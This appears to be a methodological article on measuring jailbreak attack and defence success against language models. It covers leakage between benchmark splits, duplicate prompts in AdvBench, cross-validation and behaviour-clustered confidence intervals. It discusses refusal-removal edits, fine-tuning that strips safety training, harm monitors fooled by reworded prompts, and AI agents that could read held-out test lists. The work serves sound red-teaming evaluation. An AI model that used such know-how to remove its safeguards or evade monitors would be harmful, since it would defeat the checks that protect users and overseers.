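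The 90% starting rate should be read with care because the researchers built the test set against that same model. They rewrote prompts that had failed to draw a harmful response from it, which raised the rate from 79% to 91% before final checks. The undefended model gave harmful responses to roughly half the prompts in AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which the researchers had not adapted in this way. The defence still worked on all three. A competing defence did better on JailbreakBench and HarmBench than on the disguised prompts, but much of its output on AdvBench broke down into unusable text, a difference that testing on any one of these lists would have missed.

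| Work | Fitted on | Settings chosen on | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 prompts from one list | 100 more from the same list | 972 prompts, mostly from other benchmarks |
| Vu and Nguyen | 416 AdvBench requests | similarity between directions, without verdicts | the other 104 AdvBench requests |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 prompts from four collections | layer compared on the test prompts | 100 JailbreakBench prompts |
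| Ding and colleagues | calibration data | calibration data | 900 disguised prompts, then three public benchmarks |

When researchers split a single list of prompts, as Vu and Nguyen did, lower success on the held-out part is evidence that the score on the fitting prompts is optimistic, but the split does not test whether the edit works on other kinds of requests. Fitting on some benchmarks and scoring on others tests that, but a change in the success rate can then reflect both optimism and a difference in difficulty. An evaluator can separate the two by scoring the same edit on held-out prompts from the fitting list and on prompts from other sources, using the same measure of refusal throughout and reporting the unedited model's refusal rate on each set.

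## How held-out splits are built and how they leak

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) divides its 510 behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours, or on behaviours "semantically identical" to them. The semantically identical behaviours are much harder to avoid than the 410 listed ones, because public lists contain behaviours that repeat one another or were taken from other lists.

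### The HarmBench split and its users

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know how well automated attacks work without manual adjustment. They argue that an attack is no longer automated if a researcher tunes it by hand for every behaviour. Among earlier evaluations of automated attacks, they found only one with an official set of held-out behaviours, a 2023 competition on attacking LLMs.

They drew the split by stratified sampling, which divides a list into classes and samples from each. Here the classes combined the type of harm with the form of the behaviour, and the researchers then adjusted the numbers by hand:

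| Form of behaviour | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (the request stands alone) | 40 | 160 |
| Contextual (the request refers to a supplied text) | 20 | 80 |
| Copyright | 20 | 80 |
| With an image | 20 | 90 |
| All | 100 | 410 |

The balance matters because the forms differ in difficulty. In the 2024 experiments, attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual behaviours than on standard ones, and rarely on copyright behaviours, where an attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the protected text. A test split with too many contextual behaviours would have made any attack look more effective. The balance across types of harm is only approximate because the researchers revised those categories after drawing the split.

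Later papers have used the split in different ways. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) chose its attack configuration on 41 standard validation behaviours and reported final results on 159 standard test behaviours (each differs by one from the count above). It also used the 41 validation behaviours for its ablations, which compare versions of a method with parts removed. This is good practice because it avoids repeatedly evaluating on the test set. *Membrane* uses 80 training and 320 test behaviours, which match the sizes of the official sets without the image behaviours.

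*Badllama 3* (2024) removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning and scored the result on both parts of the HarmBench split, because the fine-tuning did not involve HarmBench. That is a sound reason if HarmBench results played no part in choosing settings and the fine-tuning data contained no rewordings of HarmBench behaviours. The data needs checking because Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours on AdvBench and the 2023 competition's list. *AutoDAN-Turbo* had less reason to ignore the split, since it built its library from all 400 text behaviours before the scored pass.

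### What an evaluator can hold out

A HarmBench-style split holds out behaviours, but an evaluator can also hold out something narrower, such as the wording of a request, or broader, such as a whole category of harm. The choice determines which claim a good result supports.

| Held out | How the evaluator does it | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Reword the training behaviours | The method does not depend on the exact text of a request |
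| Behaviour | Keep some behaviours, in all their wordings, out of training | The method works on new behaviours of the same kind |
| Category of harm | Keep every behaviour in a category out of training | The method works on kinds of harm that it was not fitted on |
| Source list | Score on a list that other people compiled | The method does not depend on how one group chose and phrased its requests |
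| Target model | Score on models that nobody used to build or tune the method | The method carries over to other models |

Under the definitions used here, reworded training behaviours are still seen behaviours. In the other rows, passing one test does not imply passing the tests above it. For example, an attack that works on a new target model with the behaviours it trained on may still fail on new behaviours. To claim that an attack generalises to both new models and new behaviours, an evaluator has to score new behaviours on new models.

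Behaviour-level splits can miss failures that a category-level split would detect. For example, the overfitting in *Jailbreak-Zero* appeared as a drop in performance on safety policies outside the training set, which a test on new examples from the trained policies could not have detected.

Testing a defence on prompts from the same sources as its training data can overstate how well it works. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors that read a model's internal activity to recognise harmful prompts. They measured the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On 600 held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, every such monitor reached at least 0.998. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.96 to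 0.98, which suggests that vocabulary alone almost separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The researchers then used 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. Latent Guard, a published monitor, fell to a median of 0.62 over 15 models, and the word-counting classifier fell to 0.75. The researchers had kept near-duplicates from falling on both sides of the split, so copied prompts cannot explain the near-perfect scores on the earlier 600 requests. A method can also learn the style that prompts from one source share.

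### Repeated requests in AdvBench

AdvBench has 520 entries, but Mazeika and colleagues (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours among them, using both automated and manual comparison. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) mentions several dozen entries that are effectively the same request.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every entry with every other and varied the similarity score at which two entries count as duplicates. At a strict threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench entries were near-identical to another entry. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85, but its mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

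The developers of PAIR, an automated attack from 2023, removed the repetition in AdvBench by cutting it to 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues still used those 50 in 2026 to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. A list this short leaves few behaviours to divide between training and testing.

A random split of the full list produces two parts with no entry in common, and it still exposes the method to most of the test requests in other words. Suppose a share s of the entries goes to training, drawn one entry at a time. If a test entry has d near-duplicates elsewhere in the list, then

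P(at least one near-duplicate is in training) ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ᵈ

The two counts give a range for exposure in AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter's figure implies that at least 89% of entries have a near-duplicate. The minimum exposure assumes that each of these entries has only one. Mazeika and colleagues' count implies an average of nine wordings per behaviour, or eight near-duplicates for each entry.

The table applies this to four studies that divided all 520 entries. Two of them, on an attacker LLM and on steering, came up earlier. The third, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), used 286 entries for training, 26 for development and 208 for testing. The fourth, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), on a defence, used half for training and half for testing. The figures assume that the researchers drew entries at random without grouping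 the duplicates.

| Work | Share of AdvBench in training | Test entries exposed, minimum | Test entries exposed, nine wordings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and Nguyen | 80% | 71% | almost all |
| Paulus and colleagues | 60% | 53% | almost all |
| Tava, all training entries | 55% | 49% | almost all |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 50% | 45% | almost all |
| Tava, the 96 entries used in one run | 18% | 16% | 81% |

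Exposure hides optimism. Let p be the success rate on seen behaviours, q the rate on really new ones, and λ the share of test entries with a near-duplicate in training. If a near-duplicate is as good as a seen request, the test rate is λp + (1 − λ)q, and

measured optimism = (1 − λ)(p − q)

The attacker from the earlier example has a 90% success rate on seen behaviours and 50% on new ones. If λ is 71%, it scores about 78% on the test entries, so the measured optimism is 12 points, although the true figure is 40.

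Attacks probably do slightly worse on near-duplicates of training requests than on the training requests themselves. Paulus and colleagues measured a 15-point gap between training and test results on AdvBench at one attempt per behaviour, which would be hard to explain if almost every test request had a perfect substitute in the training set. The gap may well be larger for test behaviours that are distinct from those in training.

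Repetition also makes the test set smaller than it looks. One fifth of AdvBench is 104 entries, but one fifth of its distinct behaviours is about 12.

HarmBench's official split leaks much less. If 16% of HarmBench's entries have a near-duplicate and the researchers ignored this when they drew the 100 validation behaviours, about 3% of the test behaviours would have a near-duplicate in the validation set.

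### Lists that share entries

A second public list used for testing can share behaviours with the training list. Chao and colleagues took 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the 2023 competition, and wrote the other 55 themselves. Souly and colleagues took about 10% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts from AdvBench. If a method trains on AdvBench, either list is held out only after the shared entries are removed.

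*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* removed AdvBench prompts from StrongREJECT, leaving 288 of 313. This removed the overlap between the two lists but not the repetition within AdvBench.

Young compared the 972 held-out harmful prompts with the public list that had supplied the prompts for fitting and search. In all, 44 of the held-out prompts matched one on that list:

| Source of held-out prompts | Prompts | Exact matches | Approximate matches | Share matched |
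|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 11 | 6 | 17% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 1 | 8% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 159 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| XSTest | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious-code requests | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 972 | 36 | 8 | 5% |

The fitting list probably contains much of AdvBench. Nearly all the matches are in the two lists that borrowed from AdvBench, and StrongREJECT has 25 exact matches, the same number that the sparse-autoencoder researchers removed.

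The effect on the overall result is small but would be larger for JailbreakBench alone. If an edited model refused 30% of the new prompts and none of the matched ones, its refusal rate would be 28.6% on all 972 prompts and 24.9% on the JailbreakBench prompts. The 44 matches are a minimum, because comparing texts finds copies and close variants but can miss the same request in entirely different words.

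Overlap between development and test prompts does not always undermine a result. Golchin and Wetter used AdvBench and HarmBench to develop a method of rewriting requests, then tested it on StrongREJECT to see whether it generalised. Its average success rate over the target models was 88%. About 10% of StrongREJECT's prompts come from AdvBench. Even if the method had succeeded on all of them, its success rate on the rest would have been almost 87%.

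An attacker LLM may have seen public benchmark requests, and discussions of attacks on them, in its original training data. Comparing the lists of behaviours in each split cannot detect this exposure. The only good protection is to test on newly written, unpublished behaviours.

### A procedure for splitting a list

The following order of work prevents the leaks described so far, apart from that earlier contact.

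1. Remove exact copies, both within each list and between lists.
2. Group the remaining entries that ask for the same thing.
3. Assign whole groups to training, development or test.
4. Balance the categories of harm across the three parts.
5. Fix the lists and record a hash of each before any training.
6. Choose all settings and checkpoints on the development behaviours.
7. Freeze the carried state.
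8. Score the test behaviours once.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, was filtered for near-duplicates using a rule that also suits lists of harmful requests. After removing exact copies, its developers converted each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They went through the queries in a fixed order and dropped any whose cosine similarity to an accepted query was 0.85 or more (identical embeddings score 1), which left 368. A manual review then removed near-duplicates that the threshold had missed and some mislabelled non-English examples, which left 322.

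Dropping duplicates and grouping them require slightly different rules. Suppose entry B is above the similarity threshold with both A and C, but A and C are just below it with each other. If A comes first, the developers' rule keeps A and C and drops B. A split that keeps all three should put them in one group, because otherwise B would resemble an entry on the other side. Long chains of similar entries can merge a whole topic into one group, so someone has to read the borderline pairs.

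A group should also include anything made from the same request. Mishra and colleagues use "leak groups", which contain near-duplicates, rewrites together with their originals, and pairs of prompts that differ only slightly. In the sparse-autoencoder study, the researchers split the 808 requests before applying 12 known attacks to each, so all 12 versions of a request stayed on the same side of the split. If they had split the resulting 9,696 prompts at random, almost every test prompt would have had another version of the same request in training.

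A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. To assign groups to the test set, an evaluator can hash each group's name together with a published seed, sort the groups in each category by the result, and take them in order until the test set has its share. Anyone can then reproduce the split, and nobody can quietly redraw it until the results look better. If the evaluator instead assigns groups by a fixed cut-off on the hash, adding groups later does not move the old ones, but the split matches the intended proportions less exactly.

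*All you need to break LLMs* splits JailbreakBench 60/40 and balances the split by category, so each of the ten categories has six behaviours in training and four in the test. A random draw of 40 test behaviours that ignored category would typically include anywhere from one to seven from a given category. Four behaviours are still far too few to give a useful success rate for a single category.

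**Fixing the lists.** A hash can also show whether a file has changed, since changing a single character gives a different value. Tava prepared, hashed and stored every list before training, and a run could not start if the count or the hash did not match. This protects against accidental changes, such as a reshuffled file that moves test behaviours into training. It does not show whether near-duplicates appear in both the training and test lists, or whether somebody has already looked at the test results.

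**Development and final scoring.** Tava's study also shows why development behaviours count as seen. After each update, the attacker wrote attacks for the 26 development behaviours. Tava ended training partly because of those results and partly because of the budget. The study therefore describes its reported confidence intervals as nominal. The runs did not use the 208 test behaviours, so these remained available for a final score, as did a second test set of 172 HarmBench behaviours.

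The final score remains a valid held-out result only if nobody changes the method in response to it. An evaluator who finds a bug after scoring and has to repeat the test should report both results. If the evaluator improves the method and tries again, the test behaviours have become development behaviours, and the next final score needs new test behaviours.

### Dividing 100 behaviours

Every behaviour held out for testing leaves one fewer to learn from, and with a list as short as JailbreakBench, both sides of the split are small. The table gives the standard error of the test rate when the true rate is 50%, counting one verdict per behaviour.

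| Training and development | Test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 11 points |
| 60 | 40 | 8 points |
| 50 | 50 | 7 points |
| 20 | 80 | 6 points |

Development behaviours come from the training side of the split. If a developer sets aside 15 of 60 training behaviours, the method has 45 left to learn from.

A smaller training split hurts some methods more than others. An attack that generalises from a handful of behaviours, like the best one in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, leaves many for testing. A method that fits separate strategies to each kind of harm needs training examples of every kind, so a small training split would make it look weaker than it is.

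Cross-validation avoids choosing between the two. The evaluator divides the 100 behaviours into five parts, or folds, of 20, keeping near-duplicates in the same fold. A first attacker trains on folds 1 to 4 and faces fold 5, a second trains from scratch on another four folds, and so on. After five runs, every behaviour has one result from an attacker that never saw it:

cross-validated ASR = (1 / n) · Σᵢ yᵢ(state trained without the fold that contains i)

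With five-fold cross-validation, all 100 behaviours contribute to the test rate, and each attacker trains on 80. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 5 points, less than half that of a single 80/20 split. In practice the reduction is smaller, because any two attackers share 60 of their 80 training behaviours and tend to have the same weaknesses.

The cross-validated rate describes the training procedure, because it combines results from several attackers. It is a reasonable, though probably slightly low, estimate for a single attacker released after training on all 100 behaviours. It is a less reliable estimate for a particular attacker when runs of the same method vary widely. Progressive validation, which scores each behaviour just before the attacker learns from it, is an alternative that takes less compute.

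| | Single 60/40 split | Five-fold cross-validation | One pass of progressive validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Behaviours scored | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| What the rate describes | one finished attacker | the procedure, trained on 80 behaviours | the average state of the loop while it learns |

Cross-validation also leaks if the developer chooses settings beforehand on all 100 behaviours. The developer has to choose them again in each fold, using only that fold's training behaviours, for example 64 for fitting and 16 for development. Otherwise the result is too optimistic, as in Cawley and Talbot's comparison.

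Repeating the selection in each fold multiplies the compute needed. A refusal-removal tool that tries 100 settings per model needs 500 trials for five folds, which is feasible for a small model. Training an attacker LLM five times, with several candidate settings each time, may not be feasible. The same scheme can hold out categories by making each of JailbreakBench's ten categories a fold, which takes ten runs and tests whether the method carries over to kinds of harm it was not tuned on.

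### When an AI agent designs the method

An AI agent can now develop attacks itself by writing one, training it, reading the score and rewriting the code. This adds an outer loop around the attacker's training loop. Even if each attacker is tested only on behaviours it never trained on, the agent uses the scores to design the next attacker. After many rounds, the agent has adapted the design to those behaviours, so they have become its development set.

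The search therefore needs its own held-out behaviours, separate from those that each attacker is tested on inside the loop. It also needs held-out target models, because an agent that experiments on one family of models may settle on a design that exploits a quirk of that family. Scoring the finished method on a model that the agent never queried would reveal this, whereas new behaviours alone would not.

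The final behaviours should be stored where the agent cannot open them, since an agent with access to them can read the list or write code that treats its entries specially. Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted under similar conditions. Recording a hash of the list lets outsiders confirm later that the evaluator did not change it.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which design to test on the final behaviours. If ten agents each submit a design and the evaluator reports the best of the ten final scores, luck inflates that score just as it inflates the best score from ten configurations.

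## Confidence intervals that treat the behaviour as the unit

Even a success rate on held-out behaviours is an estimate, because the test covers only a sample of the requests someone might make. Evaluators often make many attempts on each behaviour and collect thousands of verdicts, but the margin of error depends mainly on the number of behaviours. If they treat every verdict as independent, the margin they compute can be several times too small.

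### Why attempts on one behaviour agree

A target model may refuse one request almost every time and readily comply with another, so after a few attempts on a behaviour, further attempts add little information. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied whether models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. One model gave 42 responses to each of 20 items, and 48 of the 840 responses were harmful. A single item produced 29 of the harmful responses, and twelve items produced none.

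An adaptive loop makes the attempts even less independent, since each one builds on the verdicts before it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires restarting the whole procedure with no shared state. The judge can also make the outcomes more alike, because a judge that misreads one response to a request will probably misread the others.

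### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose a test makes m attempts on each of n behaviours. Let pᵢ be the attack's true success probability on behaviour i, and let μ be the average of these probabilities. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Var(pᵢ) is the variation between behaviours, and the other term is the variation between attempts on the same behaviour. The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between behaviours:

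ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (μ(1 − μ))

If ρ is 0, all behaviours are equally hard and every attempt is fresh evidence. If ρ is 1, each behaviour always succeeds or always fails, and a second attempt adds nothing. More attempts average out only the variation within behaviours, so the variance of the measured success rate is

Var(ASR) = (1/n) · (Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/m) = (μ(1 − μ)/nm) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, takes it from survey research, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to resemble one another. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

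For example, an evaluator tests 40 behaviours with 25 attempts on each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 40% succeed, and ρ is 0.5.

- The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13.
- The 1,000 attempts are worth 1,000 / 13 ≈ 77 independent ones.
- With independent attempts, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 3 points.
- The actual margin is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 77) ≈ 11 points.

The next table shows how little the extra attempts achieve in this example.

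| Attempts per behaviour | Total attempts | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | ±15.2 points |
| 2 | 80 | 53 | ±13.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 67 | ±11.8 points |
| 25 | 1,000 | 77 | ±10.9 points |
| no limit | no limit | 80 | ±10.7 points |

The effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 80 here, however many attempts the evaluator makes on each behaviour. Spreading the same 1,000 attempts over 200 behaviours, with five on each, would reduce the margin of error to about 5 percentage points.

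Related measurements suggest that a ρ of 0.5 is plausible. Burnat and Davidson's counts imply a ρ of at least 0.4, which makes their 840 responses equivalent to fewer than 50 independent ones for estimating the rate of harmful responses. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

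Repeated verdicts from a judge can be even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the same kind of adjustment for capability benchmarks. For Anthropic models of the time, allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that poses the same problems in many languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

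Miller also worked out how many repeated answers are worth collecting. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/3. Collecting two answers per question instead of one then reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected.

Temperature controls how random the target model's output is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the noise between attempts, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. In an example with evenly spread success probabilities, a temperature of zero makes every question a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions. For a jailbreak that sends the same input each time, ρ would then be close to 1, and repeating the attempt would be pointless.

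### The behaviour-clustered bootstrap

The formulas above need an estimate of ρ. The behaviour-clustered bootstrap avoids this by imitating the way the test list came about, as a random draw of behaviours. It takes the n tested behaviours and their verdicts and works as follows:

1. Draw n behaviours at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
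2. Keep all the attempts on each drawn behaviour. If a behaviour appears twice, its attempts count twice.
3. Compute the success rate on this resampled list.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the resulting rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling whole behaviours keeps the attempts on each behaviour together, which preserves their correlation. In the example with 40 behaviours, the interval would run from about 29% to 51%. Resampling the 1,000 attempts individually would give about 37% to 43%.

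When each behaviour has only one outcome, step 2 has nothing to keep together, so the procedure is the ordinary bootstrap on n outcomes and the design effect is 1. This applies to any test that makes a single attempt per behaviour, and to ASR@k, which reduces k attempts to one success or failure. Clustering therefore does no harm where it is unnecessary. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses to a prompt. Prompts rarely recurred there, and allowing for correlation within prompts multiplied the typical standard error by 1.000.

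Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had LLM judges assess the same records of agent behaviour several times, with the safety policy reworded. They prove that resampling whole items gives valid confidence intervals when there are many items. To do so, they group all the observations on one item into a single list of numbers. Verdicts within a list may depend on each other, but the lists for different items are independent, so standard bootstrap theory applies to the lists. Resampling individual verdicts would treat correlated observations as independent and make the intervals too narrow.

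The proof assumes that the items are independent random draws. Near-duplicates in the list violate this assumption, so the evaluator has to resample whole groups of related behaviours.

The effect of the resampling unit depends on the data. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write a research proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, which gave six pairs of proposals per set and 1,200 pairs in all. Resampling the sets instead of the pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

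Those figures correspond to a ρ of only about 0.05 to 0.12. A jailbreak test with many attempts on behaviours of very unequal difficulty should show a much larger effect. In the 40-behaviour example, the correct interval is 3.6 times as wide as the naive one.

An evaluator who makes the same number of attempts on every behaviour can also do without the bootstrap. Averaging the attempts on each of the n behaviours gives n success rates, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error of the overall success rate. Miller prefers this kind of calculation and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does such clustered and paired calculations on evaluation results.

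### Two ways to average unequal numbers of attempts

If every behaviour gets the same number of attempts, the share of successful attempts equals the average of the behaviours' own success rates. With unequal numbers the two can be far apart. Let behaviour i have cᵢ successes in mᵢ attempts. Then

attempt-pooled rate = Σᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

behaviour-weighted rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ cᵢ / mᵢ

Suppose a loop makes 5 attempts on each of 20 easy behaviours and succeeds 80% of the time, then makes 45 attempts on each of 20 hard ones and succeeds 10% of the time. The attempt-pooled rate is 170 / 1,000 = 17%, and the behaviour-weighted rate is 45%. The pooled rate is low because the loop made most of its attempts on the hard behaviours, so it reflects how the attempt budget was divided more than it reflects the target model.

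Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, use the pooled rate as their headline figure for attacks on coding agents and define the weighted rate separately. Their bootstrap draws whole cases and recomputes the pooled rate each time, so the total number of attempts varies between resamples. The bootstrap works for either rate, as long as step 3 computes the rate the evaluator reports.

Neither average works well if the loop stops as soon as it succeeds. If each independent attempt at a behaviour has a 10% chance of success and the loop runs until its first success, the behaviour's recorded rate is 1 divided by the number of attempts, which averages about 26%. Evaluators of such loops should fix a budget of k attempts and report ASR@k.

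The numerator and denominator also have to count the same thing. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, which is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

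### Comparing two methods on the same behaviours

When two methods face the same behaviours, an unusually easy list raises both success rates. The comparison can cancel this shared luck by using the difference on each behaviour. If dᵢ is method A's success rate on behaviour i minus method B's, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = √(Var(dᵢ) / n)

The paired bootstrap also resamples behaviours. For each behaviour it draws, it keeps the attempts of both methods, so step 3 computes the difference between their rates on the same resampled list.

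Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, provide a published comparison to work through. They ran one existing attack on 200 HarmBench behaviours in two ways, with its original code and inside their own framework. Each behaviour has one outcome per version, and the original succeeded on 65% of behaviours against 76% for theirs. The counts are:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 105 | 25 |
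| **Original fails** | 47 | 23 |

Only the 72 behaviours on which the versions disagree bear on the difference. With dᵢ = 1 on 47 behaviours, −1 on 25 and 0 on the rest:

average difference = (47 − 25) / 200 = 0.11

Var(dᵢ) = 72/200 − 0.11² ≈ 0.348

SE = √(0.348 / 200) ≈ 0.042

The gain is 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 19. The new version is probably better, but the improvement could be small or large.

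Dou and Yang give a separate bootstrap interval for each version, 58.0% to 71.5% and 70.0% to 82.0%. The slight overlap does not show that the difference could be chance, because two intervals can overlap while the interval for the difference excludes zero. Dou and Yang report that the difference is significant at p < 0.001, but their counts support a weaker claim. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired successes and failures, compares 47 with 25 and gives a p-value of about 0.01. An unpaired test gives about 0.015.

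Pairing made little difference here because the two versions tended to fail on different behaviours. The correlation between their outcomes was only 0.15, and an unpaired interval would run from about 2 to 20 points. Pairing helps more when the methods tend to fail on the same behaviours.

Dou and Yang also compared their framework with an older one on a second attack, and concluded that theirs reproduces the attack more effectively. Their framework succeeded on 91.0% of behaviours and the older one on 87.5%. Only their framework succeeded on 22 behaviours, and only the older one succeeded on 15. The paired interval for the 3.5-point difference runs from about −2 to +9 points, so the comparison does not show which framework is better.

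The bootstrap is most useful for statistics that have no simple standard error. Tava measured how much variety an attacker LLM's attacks lost during training by dividing the trained attacker's diversity by the untrained attacker's. It resampled the behaviours 2,000 times, keeping each behaviour's eight attacks together and using the same behaviours for both attackers in each resample. Under a criterion set in advance, diversity counted as reduced only if the whole interval lay below 0.75, among other conditions. After eight rounds of training, one run had a ratio of 0.67 but missed the criterion because its interval reached 0.754. After twelve rounds, the three runs had ratios between 0.61 and 0.63, and no interval went above 0.704.

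### Tests with few behaviours

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. With few results, the interval can be badly wrong. For example, an attack that succeeds on 1 of 20 behaviours gets an interval from −5% to 15%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

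Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples, which include most lists of harmful behaviours. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 examples, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and even less often for smaller tests. The ordinary bootstrap interval also contained the true rate less often than it should, because the method only resamples the few results available.

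When each behaviour has one outcome, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are easy replacements. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, effectively adds about two successes and two failures to the data. For 1 success in 20, it runs from 1% to 24%. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test. After S successes on n behaviours, the plausible values of the true rate follow the distribution

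Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S)

and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution are the ends of the interval.

Repeated attempts call for a model with two levels. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the attack has an overall success rate θ, and each behaviour has its own rate θᵢ:

θᵢ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The parameter d controls how alike the behaviours are and corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 1/(1 + d). The analysis estimates d together with the success rate θ, so uncertainty about the correlation widens the interval for θ. In simulations of grouped questions, this was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data.

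The simulations favour the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same prior that the analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues took the true rates from other sources, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

Anglin's results suggest that simpler methods can work as well. Anglin simulated a classifier that is right 90% of the time on texts from different people, with a ρ of about 0.1, and drew samples of 5 to 50 people. The people correspond to behaviours and their texts to attempts. With about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and its coverage fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

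Several corrections brought coverage close to 95%:

- **Adjusted formula.** The evaluator puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, after reducing it to allow for the small number of groups. In the example with 40 behaviours, the effective size drops from 77 to 72 and the interval runs from 29% to 52%.
- **Artificial group.** Before resampling, the evaluator adds one invented behaviour with one success and one failure. This helped most in very small samples, but was not enough alone when each person had 30 texts. At 20 people, the cluster bootstrap with this addition still covered only 91.7%.
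- **Two-stage resampling.** After drawing a behaviour, the evaluator also resamples its attempts. Together with the artificial group this reached 94.7% at 20 people. With only about three texts per person it made the intervals too wide, because the differences between the groups' averages already include the noise between attempts.

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She or he suggests reporting the exact interval for the raw counts alongside an interval from a model of the correlation, such as a two-level model. This is consistent with Anglin's result, since the Wilson formula is an approximation that also works with fractional sample sizes.

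Statistical methods can also disagree when harmful responses are rare. Burnat and Davidson tested whether a model's safety training had changed its reaction to test-like prompts. For refusals, the standard clustered test gave p = 0.050 and a bootstrap over the 20 items gave p = 0.062. For harmful responses, the bootstrap's p-value rose to 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples showed an effect in the same direction. They attributed this to a known problem with standard errors for rare events. With 20 items, one of which produced most of the harmful responses, there is too little data to tell whether the effect on harmful responses is real.

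### When no attack succeeds

If an attack fails on every behaviour, every resampled list also contains only failures, so the bootstrap returns an interval from 0% to 0%. Dinu and Zeba point out that such an interval is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty". The normal formula gives the same misleading interval.

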